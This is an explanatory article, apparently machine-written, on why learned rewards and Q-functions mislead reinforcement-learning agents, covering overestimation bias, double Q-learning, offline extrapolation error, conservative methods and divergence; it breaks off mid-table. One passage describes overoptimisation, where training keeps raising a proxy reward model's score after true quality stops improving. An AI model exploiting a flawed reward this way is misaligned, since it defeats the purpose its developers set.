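# Why learned rewards and Q-functions become unreliable in high-dimensional sequential decision problems

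## What are learned rewards and Q-functions, and what must they generalise to?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program, or agent, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Researchers have used this method to train game players, robot controllers and, since about 2022, the language models behind chat assistants. Many of these systems use a learned reward model, a learned value function, or both. A reward model scores how good an outcome is when nobody can write down a formula for the score. A value function, or the closely related Q-function, predicts how much reward will follow. Engineers fit both to a limited set of examples, but the agent then uses them in situations that those examples may barely cover.

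### The decision problem

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma). "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A single image from a robot's camera breaks this assumption because it doesn't show speed. The same action can lead to different places from identical images, so the designer has to add velocity or some earlier images to the state.

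Bista calls the reward "part of the model, not a fact of nature", although it looks like the most solid of the five parts. For a fleet of drones that serve as flying base stations, the reward might be a score for service quality minus penalties for energy use, collisions and broken constraints. Somebody has to choose the weights. The drones waste energy if service has too much weight, and they serve people badly if energy use does.

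A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the shorter route. One can also read γ as the chance that the agent continues after each step, with a chance of 1 − γ that the step is its last. If a step takes a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 decisions, or two seconds, over which the agent has to predict rewards.

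The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q is more convenient for choosing actions because the agent can take the available action with the highest Q-value, which is the greedy policy. With only V, the agent would also need to know where each action leads. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average.

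### The Bellman equation and the Q-learning update

The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state on. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, applies this to expected values. For the best possible policy it reads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, because the best policy will take the best of them. The equation replaces an infinite sum with a relation between neighbouring states. When the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, a computer can solve it by repeatedly putting its current estimates into the right-hand side. Each full sweep shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its former size.

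Usually nobody knows the probabilities, and the agent has only its experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses that experience one step at a time. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in s′ and revises one number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, which combines one real reward with an estimate of all later rewards. Subtracting the old value of Q(s, a) from the target gives the temporal-difference (TD) error. The learning rate η (eta) is the fraction of that error the update removes, so η = 1 removes all of it and η = 0.1 removes a tenth. Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, and TD learning means learning values by bootstrapping from the next state.

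In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly, and a look-up table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that this last condition might seem strong, but said that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

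### A value passing backwards

A small example from Murphy illustrates the update. Three states, s1 to s3, are arranged in a column from top to bottom, with an exit beyond each end. The agent can move up or down. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom exit and 0 for every other move. Let γ be 0.9 and η be 1, and let every Q-value start at 0. Murphy's agent wanders a little, but here it starts at s1 and moves straight down each time to keep the arithmetic simple.

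On the first walk, the step from s1 gives no reward and leads to a state whose values are all 0, so Q(s1, down) stays at 0, and so does Q(s2, down) for the same reason. The step from s3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, so Q(s3, down) becomes 1. On the second walk, the step from s2 still gives no reward, but it leads to s3, whose highest value is now 1, so Q(s2, down) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third walk, Q(s1, down) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

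| | Q(s1, down) | Q(s2, down) | Q(s3, down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After walk 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Further walks don't change these values. Once the agent tries "up" in each state, the values for that action become 0.81 in s3, 0.73 in s2, and 0 in s1, where it leads to the exit with no reward. In s3, the correct action beats the wrong one by only 0.19, because a wrong step there only delays the reward by two moves. The greedy policy depends on these gaps, so adding 5 to every entry would not change the agent's behaviour, but an error of 0.2 in a single entry could reverse a choice.

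### Where the targets and the data come from

Instead of bootstrapping, the agent can finish a run and use the total discounted reward as its target, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate. In the column of three states, this gives s1 its correct value of 0.81 after one walk, while TD learning took three. But when outcomes are random, each total includes the randomness of every step in the run, so estimates vary widely and the agent must average over many runs. It also has to wait for each run to end. A TD target is available after one step and includes only that step's randomness, but it also includes any error in the estimate for the next state. Many methods compromise by adding up n real rewards and using an estimate for the rest.

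On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy that gathers the data, while off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from data gathered by another. Suppose the agent moves down from s2 to s3 and then, as an experiment, moves up. SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, builds its target from the action the agent actually takes next, so it moves Q(s2, down) towards 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one, so its target stays at 0.9. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, and it can learn from data gathered by old versions of the agent or from the logs of a different system.

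Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. This suits medicine or driving, where experiments are dangerous, but it also means that the agent cannot try an action to check its estimate.

Taking the maximum over actions is easy when there are only two, but a robot arm whose motors accept any torque in a range has infinitely many. Methods for such problems often train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and it outputs an action directly. The critic is the learned value function or Q-function, and training adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. In some methods, the critic estimates only the expected return from a state, and the actor is adjusted according to whether the rewards it collected exceeded that estimate. In both cases, the quality of the actor's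 updates depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

### Why a table will not do

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. A computer that visited a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to visit them all once, and the convergence proof assumes that every legal move is tried in every position infinitely many times. Backgammon is still small compared with problems whose states are camera images or pages of text. Each variable added to the description of a state multiplies the number of possible states, a problem called the curse of dimensionality.

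The usual answer is to replace the table with a neural network, Q(s, a; θ), where θ stands for the network's weights. Training takes a batch of recorded steps, computes the target for each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. Updating a table changes only one entry, but because the network uses the same weights for every state, updating it also changes its output for many other states, including ones the agent has never encountered. This is the reason for using a network. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s reached the level of the best human players after training on a tiny fraction of the possible positions, because its network generalised the values it learned for those positions to similar ones.

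In a table, an entry that the agent has never updated still holds its starting value, and we can count how often the agent visited each entry. A network returns a number for every input, and we cannot tell from that number alone whether the data included any similar inputs. Extrapolation error is error in the estimated value of state-action pairs that are rare in the data or absent from it.

### Two learned signals

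So far the reward has come from the environment, but often there is no formula for it. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft whose written goal is to shear a sheep for wool. The agent cannot see the game's internal state, and a single frame may not show whether it has succeeded. MineCLIP, a reward model for this game, learned from a large collection of videos paired with text to score how well the last several frames match a written goal. For language models, developers more often collect judgements from people, or from other models, about which of two responses is better, and train a reward model to predict them. The learned score is called the proxy reward, and the better measure of quality it stands in for is called the gold reward.

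A reward model and a value function are easy to confuse because both take in a situation and return a number. A reward model scores an outcome, and the score should not depend on who produced the outcome or what they will do next. A value function predicts the sum of future rewards under a particular policy, so the correct prediction changes with the policy, even if the environment and the reward stay the same. One can test a value function by running the policy many times and comparing the average return with the prediction. Testing a reward model requires going back to the people whose judgement it imitates, or finding some other measure of quality.

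Errors in a learned reward affect the agent differently from errors in a Q-function, as the column of three states can show. Suppose that a reward model wrongly gives the top exit a score of 1.2. Even if Q-learning then works perfectly, it can lead the agent to the wrong exit. Moving up is worth 1.2 in s1 and 1.08 in s2, against 0.97 and 0.9 for moving down, so the agent heads for the worthless exit from both states. Its value function accurately predicts the return under the learned reward, but that reward is wrong. More practice in the same environment will not help, because the reward model gives that exit the same score on every visit. Training that keeps raising a proxy reward after the gold reward has stopped rising is called overoptimisation.

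Now suppose that the reward is right but the estimate for moving up in s2 is 0.95 instead of 0.73. The agent in s2 goes up to s1, comes back down, and repeats this until the estimate changes, without ever collecting the reward. An agent that keeps learning from its own steps would soon correct the estimate, since the next update has a target of 0.9 × 0.81. An offline agent whose dataset contains no upward move from s2 has no data to correct it. When a system uses both a learned reward and a learned value function, the errors compound, because the value function can be wrong about a reward that is itself wrong.

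### Accuracy on which states?

The accuracy of a learned function is an average over states, so calling the function accurate means little unless we know which states were included. At least three distributions of states matter, and a function can be accurate on one and inaccurate on another.

Accuracy is easiest to measure on the training distribution. For a Q-function, this distribution consists of the recorded steps, in the proportions that the earlier policy produced them. For a reward model, it consists of the outcomes that somebody judged. Testing on a held-out part of the data measures accuracy only on this distribution.

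Learning changes which states the agent visits, because learned values are used to improve the policy and an improved policy goes to different places. Suppose we have 1,000 recorded steps in the column from an agent that mostly moved up, with 900 in s1, 90 in s2 and 10 in s3. If the learned value of s3 is wrong by 0.5 and the other two are exactly right, the average error over the data is 0.005. The improved policy walks from s1 to the bottom exit and passes through each state once, so the average error along its path is 0.17, more than thirty times as large, even though the environment has not changed. Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a policy of interest would meet. The same shift in distribution affects a reward model, since a policy trained to raise its score produces outcomes unlike the ones that people originally judged.

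Deployment can differ from both for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. If every deployed run began at s3, the average error at the first step would be 0.5. The environment may also be new. Murphy separates generalisation across states within one MDP from generalisation across MDPs, and illustrates the second with video games that randomly generate a new level for each run. The agent then faces a series of related problems that differ in some respect it cannot observe directly. Researchers can hold back some of the generated levels for testing. But no generator produces the environments that a household robot or an assistant with internet access will face, so whoever tests one before release has to guess what it will encounter.

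## Why do Q-functions overrate actions the data does not show, and does pessimism help?

Q-learning takes a maximum over its estimated action values to choose the greedy action and to compute update targets. When these estimates contain errors, the maximum tends to fall on an action whose value is overestimated, even if the errors average to zero. The overestimation is worst for actions that never appear in the data, because nothing in the data limits the size of their errors.

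### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose that a state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but the largest of the ten is almost always above 0. Its expected value is 1.54, according to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics. With 1,000 actions, it rises to 3.24, calculated with an integral from Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this upward bias as a prime reason why Q-learning failed when researchers combined it with neural networks.

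A machine with many joints reaches such numbers quickly, because an action is a combination of settings, one for each joint. If each motor has ten possible torques, every extra joint multiplies the number of candidates by ten:

| Joints | Possible actions | Expected maximum when all are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | about 5.3 |

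The overestimate grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of joints, but the amount of data per action shrinks much faster. A million recorded steps would contain each action 1,000 times on average for an arm with three joints, but only 0.1 times for an arm with seven, and those steps are also divided among different states. So each estimate gets noisier as the number of possible actions grows.

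Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. They showed that when n actions have equal value, each target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. This is the worst case, because the bias shrinks when one action is so much better than the rest that the errors cannot change which action ranks first. They expected the bias to be close to the worst case in navigation problems, because many small movements lead to almost the same place, and further below it in games, because a position often has few good moves.

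The figures in the table are for independent errors, but a network uses the same weights for every action, so whatever raises one estimate tends to raise others. If the errors of ten actions have a correlation of 0.9, their expected maximum falls from 1.54 to 0.49. If all ten errors are identical, taking the maximum adds no bias of its own and the ranking stays correct.

The bias does not require independent errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if m actions have equal true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. With ten actions and C = 1, that is 1/3. The bias is this small only when nine actions are overestimated by 1/3 and one is underestimated by 3. That pattern is unusual, so the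 bias is typically larger.

The bias also appeared in an experiment without any noise. Ten actions had the same true value in every state. A separate polynomial estimated each action's value from exact samples at a limited set of states, with a different pair of neighbouring states left out for each action. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. More flexible polynomials, which passed through every sample, made the overestimates larger because they swung more widely between the samples. A bigger network may therefore not fix the bias.

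### How the bias accumulates

Let b be the amount the maximum adds to each target. After one update, the estimate is too high by b. The next target contains that estimate, multiplied by γ, plus a new b, so the error becomes b + γb, then b + γb + γ²b, and so on towards b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ is 0.99. Suppose a task has a single reward of 1 at the end and each of ten estimates has a standard error of 0.01. The maximum adds about 0.015 to each target, which can accumulate to an overestimate of 1.5, when the largest possible return is 1.

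*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates this overestimation in a simulation of roulette, where the agent could place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. With γ = 0.95, after 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, which is what a steady profit of $1.13 per spin would be worth. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced the values to about $9.60. Because the estimates were in a table, the convergence proof of Watkins and Dayan applies and the values would eventually have become correct, but 100,000 updates per action were far too few. The error had little effect on the ranking of the bets, which had nearly equal values, but it made walking away look $22 worse than gambling.

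The networks that Thrun and Schwartz trained did worse. Their simulated robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal with a reward of 1, and with one type of network the learned values often exceeded the targets by 10 or more. They also calculated that, for a path of 60 steps with five actions at each step, errors had to stay below 0.0094 for the correct action to keep the highest value. Neighbouring states on a long path differ so little in value that even small uneven errors change which action ranks highest.

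*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) shows that overestimates can also last longer than underestimates. Lee's example has one state and two actions, both worth 0, with γ = 0.9. The agent tries action 1 nine times out of ten and action 2 once. The estimate for action 1 starts at −20 and the estimate for action 2 at +1. Every target is 0.9 times the higher estimate, so the large negative error never enters a target, and the updates quickly raise the estimate for action 1. Action 2's target is 0.9 times its own estimate, so each update removes only a tenth of the error that a correct target would remove. With a learning rate of 0.05 and updates averaged over the agent's choices, the error of −20 is gone after 69 steps, while the error of +1 has shrunk only to 0.97. Action 1 then becomes overrated too, because its target comes from the estimate for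 action 2.

For Q-learning in general, Lee derived separate upper bounds on how long positive and negative errors can last. The bounds can allow positive errors to fade more slowly than negative ones, but because these are only upper bounds, a particular run may not show this difference.

### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because the same numbers both select an action and evaluate it. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two Q-functions, A and B, and trains each on a different random share of the experience. To update A, the algorithm finds the action a* that has the highest value in s′ according to A, but takes its value from B:

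Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

Updates to B swap the roles. If A overrates an action by chance, B is not especially likely to overrate the same one. In the example of ten worthless actions, B's estimate of the action A rates highest averages 0 instead of 1.54. In the roulette simulation, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

Double Q-learning can instead underestimate values. Suppose that one action is worth 0.5 and another 0, with the same noise as before. A picks the worse action 36% of the time, and B's estimate of the chosen action is unbiased, so the average target is 0.32 instead of 0.5. Van Hasselt proved that the expected estimate is never above the true maximum and is below it whenever A sometimes picks an inferior action. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured both biases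 on simulated slot machines with 20 to 80 arms, each worth 0 on average. After 10,000 updates, the highest value was above 0 with Q-learning and below 0 with double Q-learning, and both moved further from 0 as the number of arms grew. They proposed a compromise in which one table makes a shortlist and the other picks and evaluates the best action on it. A shortlist of one gives double Q-learning, and longer shortlists move the bias upwards, so the length has to be tuned to the problem.

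Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to DQN, the deep Q-network that researchers at Google DeepMind had trained to play Atari games from screen images. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to compute targets. Their version, Double DQN, selects the action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy. They compared each method's predictions with the discounted returns its trained agents actually collected. In the six games they showed, DQN's predictions ended well above those returns, in some cases vastly above, and scores fell when the overestimates began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer and its learning was steadier. Van Hasselt and colleagues described this setting, with deterministic games and a flexible network, as in some ways a best case for Q-learning.

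The older copy shares most of its history with the current network, so the two estimates are not fully separate. A decade later, *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still described overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Actions that nobody tried

More experience would reduce the errors described so far, but a fixed dataset adds errors that further training cannot reduce. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term extrapolation error for the error that arises when the target r + γQ(s′, a′) includes an action a′ that is rare or absent in the data for s′. This can happen because the dataset records what happened after a, but the agent's new policy chooses a′.

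When Q-values are stored in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values of a different problem, in which the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data and any unrecorded action ends the run with a reward equal to the table's starting value. The agent therefore tends to avoid unrecorded actions if the table starts at 0 and rewards are positive, but always prefers them if the table starts at 10 and returns never exceed 1. In a neural network, the values of unrecorded actions are extrapolated from recorded ones, and taking the maximum tends to select actions whose values are too high. Even recorded actions can have poor estimates, because a few samples may misrepresent a random outcome, and training gives most weight to state-action pairs that are common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy needs.

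Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward by setting continuous joint torques. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method that researchers describe as off-policy, so it should be able to learn from data gathered by any policy. In each test, one DDPG agent gathered the data and a second learned from that data without acting in the environment.

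The final-buffer dataset contained all one million steps of a training run, with a lot of random noise added to the actions so that the data would cover many states and actions. The second agent still performed worse than the first, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

For the concurrent dataset, the two agents trained at the same time on the same growing set of data. They used the same algorithm and steps, and the only difference was that the first agent chose the actions. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Poor data cannot explain the second agent's results, because the first agent learned well from the same data.

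The imitation dataset consisted of one million steps by a trained expert. The second agent failed to learn the task at all, even though the demonstrations were good. The expert rarely did anything bad, so the data contained almost no evidence that bad actions were bad. The second agent's critic extrapolated high values to actions unlike the expert's, so the agent soon chose them, and the value estimates diverged.

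The first agent's critic also extrapolates, but that agent acts on the critic's mistakes and so gathers the data that correct them, as in the column of three states. Until then the overestimate may even be useful, since it makes the agent try new actions. If the second agent's critic overrates a torque that is missing from the data, no recorded outcome contradicts the estimate. The error then enters the targets for earlier states, and further training on the same data repeats it.

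How much this matters depends on which policies gathered the data. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2019 that ordinary algorithms could learn Atari games offline about as well as online when trained on the whole 50-million-step history of a DQN agent, which includes the successes and mistakes of many successive policies. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues instead used 10 million steps from a single, partly trained agent that acted at random a fifth of the time in most episodes. Standard algorithms did poorly on this data, and several methods designed for offline learning also failed to beat the agent that had gathered it. The two findings are compatible, but a hospital or a factory is more likely to have records of one established way of working than of a long series of experiments.

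### Actors that climb the critic's errors

A maximum over a list of actions can only choose from that list, but an actor with continuous actions searches more widely. At each training step, it moves its output along the critic's gradient, the direction in which the critic's value rises. Training adjusts the critic's values at recorded actions but does not directly adjust the slope around them. The actor may therefore be moving towards better actions or only towards larger errors, and the update is the same in both cases. According to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026), policy updates selectively exploit small critic errors in this way even in environments with no randomness.

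The critic's next targets then depend on the actor's new actions. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these targets become less reliable as the actor moves further from the behaviour policy (the one that gathered the data), which makes the next actor update less reliable too.

Engineers using some newer robot policies can also end up evaluating the critic on unsupported actions. A flow policy turns random numbers into an action over many small steps, and engineers can steer it without retraining by adding the critic's gradient at each step. But the critic was trained only on finished actions, and a half-finished one may not even be a valid action. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, found that gradients taken at half-finished actions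 steered the policy to inferior final actions. Their alternative first estimates the finished action with one large step and takes the gradient there. It worked better on offline tasks with many action dimensions, so part of the problem is which actions the designer evaluates the critic on.

### Keeping the policy near the data

The simplest way to avoid errors at unfamiliar actions is not to choose those actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed alongside the Hopper tests, trains a second network G to generate actions similar to those recorded in a given state. The policy draws n candidates from G, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value:

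π(s) = the best aᵢ + ξᵢ according to Q, for a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s)

The adjustment ξ must stay between −Φ and Φ. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the method only imitates the data. It becomes ordinary Q-learning when n is very large and Φ is unrestricted. When there are only a few possible actions, a simpler rule discards any action whose estimated probability in the data is less than a fraction τ of the most common action's.

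In a table, the constraint limits the maximum in the target to actions recorded in s′. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete runs, this finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the one that gathered the data. In the Hopper tests, BCQ's value estimates stayed stable, and its performance matched or exceeded the behaviour policy's on all three datasets. BCQ also did much better than a noisy demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time, which plain imitation could not do. On clean expert data, plain imitation did best.

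A softer method lets the actor choose any action but charges it for departing from the data. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the actor to minimise

−Q(s, π(s)) − λ log π_b(π(s) | s)

where π_b is the behaviour policy. The second term grows as the chosen action becomes less likely under π_b, and λ sets its weight. A common variant, known as a behaviour-cloning penalty, charges for the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one. Another penalises the KL divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy, a measure of how far one set of action probabilities has moved from another. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy is then

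π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of 0, whatever its Q-value, but a rare action has much weaker protection. Suppose two actions are equally good, the behaviour policy takes one of them 1% of the time, and the critic overrates that one by 1. Its probability rises to 2.7% with β at 1, and to 99.6% with β at 0.1. The penalty limits the damage from critic errors only if the designer has set it with the size of those errors in mind, which is unknown in an offline problem.

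Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids unrecorded actions while it trains the critic. It removes the maximum from the target and uses a separate value function V:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

V learns from the Q-values of recorded actions, using a squared error weighted by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below V. With τ at 0.5, V settles at the average Q-value, and raising τ towards 1 moves V towards the value of the best recorded action. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, V settles at exactly τ. The critic thus learns the value of a policy better than the average behaviour without computing Q for any action outside the dataset. The agent still needs a policy to choose actions when it runs, and a policy that searches for the critic's highest value can again pick unrecorded actions that the critic overrates. Zhou and colleagues trained their critic with IQL and still had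 to take care over where they used its gradient.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Other methods leave the actor alone and make the critic pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

loss = (Q(s, a) − target)² + α [ log Σ exp Q(s, u) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum is over all actions u available in s, and a is the recorded action. The logarithm of the sum behaves like a smooth maximum, so minimizing the penalty lowers the highest action values in s and raises the value of a.

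The earlier three-state column shows the effect. The dataset contains no upward move from s2, and the network assigns 0.95 to "up" and the correct 0.9 to "down". The penalty lowers the value of "up" and raises that of "down" with equal force. The squared error soon stops "down" from rising, because its target comes from a recorded step. No recorded step counters the penalty on "up", so its value falls until the agent prefers "down". The value of "up" is still inaccurate, and may end far below the true 0.73, but the agent now makes the right choice.

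CQL treats an unrecorded action with suspicion even if it closely resembles recorded ones. An ensemble of critics tries to be more selective. Several networks with different random starting weights learn from the same data, and the target uses the lowest of their estimates:

target = r + γ · min Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The networks should agree where data are plentiful, so taking the minimum changes little there, but they tend to disagree where data are thin, which makes the minimum low. For two critics, Zhang and colleagues write this as a lower confidence bound, the mean of the two values minus a multiple of half their difference. In their experiments the multiple is 1, so the bound equals the minimum.

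Using more critics makes the target more pessimistic. In the example with ten worthless actions, taking the smaller of two independent estimates for each action reduces the expected maximum from 1.54 to about 0.7. Four estimates bring it to about 0 and ten to about −0.7. With 1,000 actions, more critics would be needed to cancel the bias. Critics with the same dataset and design can also make the same error, which taking the minimum does not remove.

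This kind of pessimism has another drawback for an agent that can still gather data. Özalp argues that disagreement between critics shows which states and actions the agent should explore, so lowering their values keeps it away from what it most needs to learn. His method uses a single critic that also predicts how much its target varies at random, and subtracts a multiple of that variation instead. Özalp's objection does not apply to an offline agent, which cannot gather new data.

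### What caution costs

These methods prevent the collapse that Fujimoto and colleagues saw on Hopper, but whether they produce a good policy depends on the data. In the column of three states, suppose that every recorded run starts in s1 and leaves by the worthless top exit. A policy confined to recorded actions must do the same. BCQ's guarantee of matching the behaviour policy still holds, but the behaviour policy earned nothing. If one recorded run had moved from s1 to s2 before turning back, and another had gone from s2 to the bottom exit, the method could join those two parts and reach the reward from s1, although no recorded run had done so. These methods can therefore improve on the recorded runs by recombining their actions, but they cannot find a good action that nobody took.

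The Atari results also support this conclusion. The version of BCQ that Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues built for games outperformed every other offline method they tried, but they likened it to robust imitation. It roughly matched, and sometimes exceeded, what the partly trained agent that generated the data would have scored without its random moves. They noted that matching that agent is often unsatisfactory. Removing random mistakes improves mediocre play, but reinforcement learning can improve it much more when the agent gathers its own data.

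Relaxing the constraint brings back the errors, and researchers have not found a setting that avoids both problems. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the weight α of CQL's penalty on tasks in which an agent had to reach given goals. A moderate increase made unsupported actions less common, but the weight that kept the policy closest to the data did not give the highest success rate. Too strong a penalty also made the critic worse at telling good actions from bad ones, and well-supported actions from poorly supported ones. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes constraining the actor or making the critic conservative as the common strategy, so most current methods still face this trade-off. The best weight is easy to find in a simulator, where researchers can run each policy and count its successes. With only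 a fixed dataset, an engineer would have to compare the policies by their estimated values, which may be wrong.

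## Why can value estimates spiral upwards when they are trained on themselves?

If taking a maximum adds a constant bias b to every target, the accumulated error levels off at b/(1 − γ), but in the offline tests on Hopper the estimates diverged. Overestimation from the maximum can't be the whole explanation, because estimates can grow without limit even in a problem with no noise, no rewards and only one action per state. The growth comes from combining three things, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad in their textbook: function approximation (a formula or network instead of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy data.

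### One weight for two states

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a two-state example in 1997. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The value function has a single weight w, and it estimates the values as w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Both estimates are correct when w is 0.

Suppose that w starts at 1, γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and the data contain only the step from state 1 to state 2. The target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and the update moves the estimate a tenth of the way there:

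w ← w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

The estimate for state 1 is now 1.08. But the same weight also sets the estimate for state 2, so the target has risen from 1.8 to 1.94, and the gap between estimate and target has widened from 0.8 to 0.86. Every further update raises w by another 8%, so after 100 updates it is about 2,200. A smaller step size only slows this growth, which occurs whenever γ is above 0.5.

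If the values were stored in a table, state 2 would stay at its starting value of 2 and state 1 would settle at 1.8. These values are wrong but stable. If w were instead trained on Monte Carlo estimates, the target would be the true return of 0, and w would shrink to 0.

On-policy data would also prevent the growth. An agent that moves through these states spends one step in state 1 and all later steps in state 2. At state 2 the target is 1.8w and the estimate is 2w, so each update multiplies w by 0.96. One of these updates for each update at state 1 is not enough to prevent growth, because 1.08 × 0.96 is above 1. Two are enough, because 1.08 × 0.96 × 0.96 is just below 1, and an on-policy agent makes many more than two.

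The downward pull weakens as γ approaches 1. When γ is 0.99, it takes 24 updates at state 2 to cancel one at state 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the example with this γ and a dataset in which state 1 has 99% of the weight. Again, w moves away from 0. The proof that on-policy learning is stable requires each state to appear in the data as often as the policy visits it in the long run. Logs from a different policy need not match those proportions.

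### What one more parameter changes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues added another learnable parameter, u, to the example, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). They updated both states equally often. With u fixed at 0, the values diverged. When they trained u as well, the values rose sharply, then fell and converged to 0.

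This happens because a large w makes u grow quickly. With γ at 0.9, u rises towards 3, and the ratio of state 2's estimate to state 1's falls from 2 to 1.25. The target for state 1 is then only 12.5% above its estimate, instead of 80%. Once u passes about 2.35, state 2 pulls w down more strongly than state 1 pulls it up, so w shrinks.

However, the extra parameter cannot make up for missing data. If training starts from w = 1 and updates only state 1, in small steps, the estimates stop growing but settle at 81 and 90. Both are badly wrong, even though they satisfy the Bellman equation for the one recorded step (0.9 × 90 = 81).

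### How often it happened in Atari games

A deep network has far more than one extra parameter, so the example alone doesn't show what happens in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They used the term "soft divergence" for cases where estimates went beyond that bound.

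Soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the network it is training. No run diverged without limit. Estimates frequently climbed past a million and then typically came back below 100, much like the two-state example with its extra parameter. Three of the settings had clear effects on plain Q-learning:

| Setting | Lower-risk choice | Higher-risk choice |
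|---|---|---|
| Real rewards before bootstrapping | 10 steps: 21% | 1 step: 94% |
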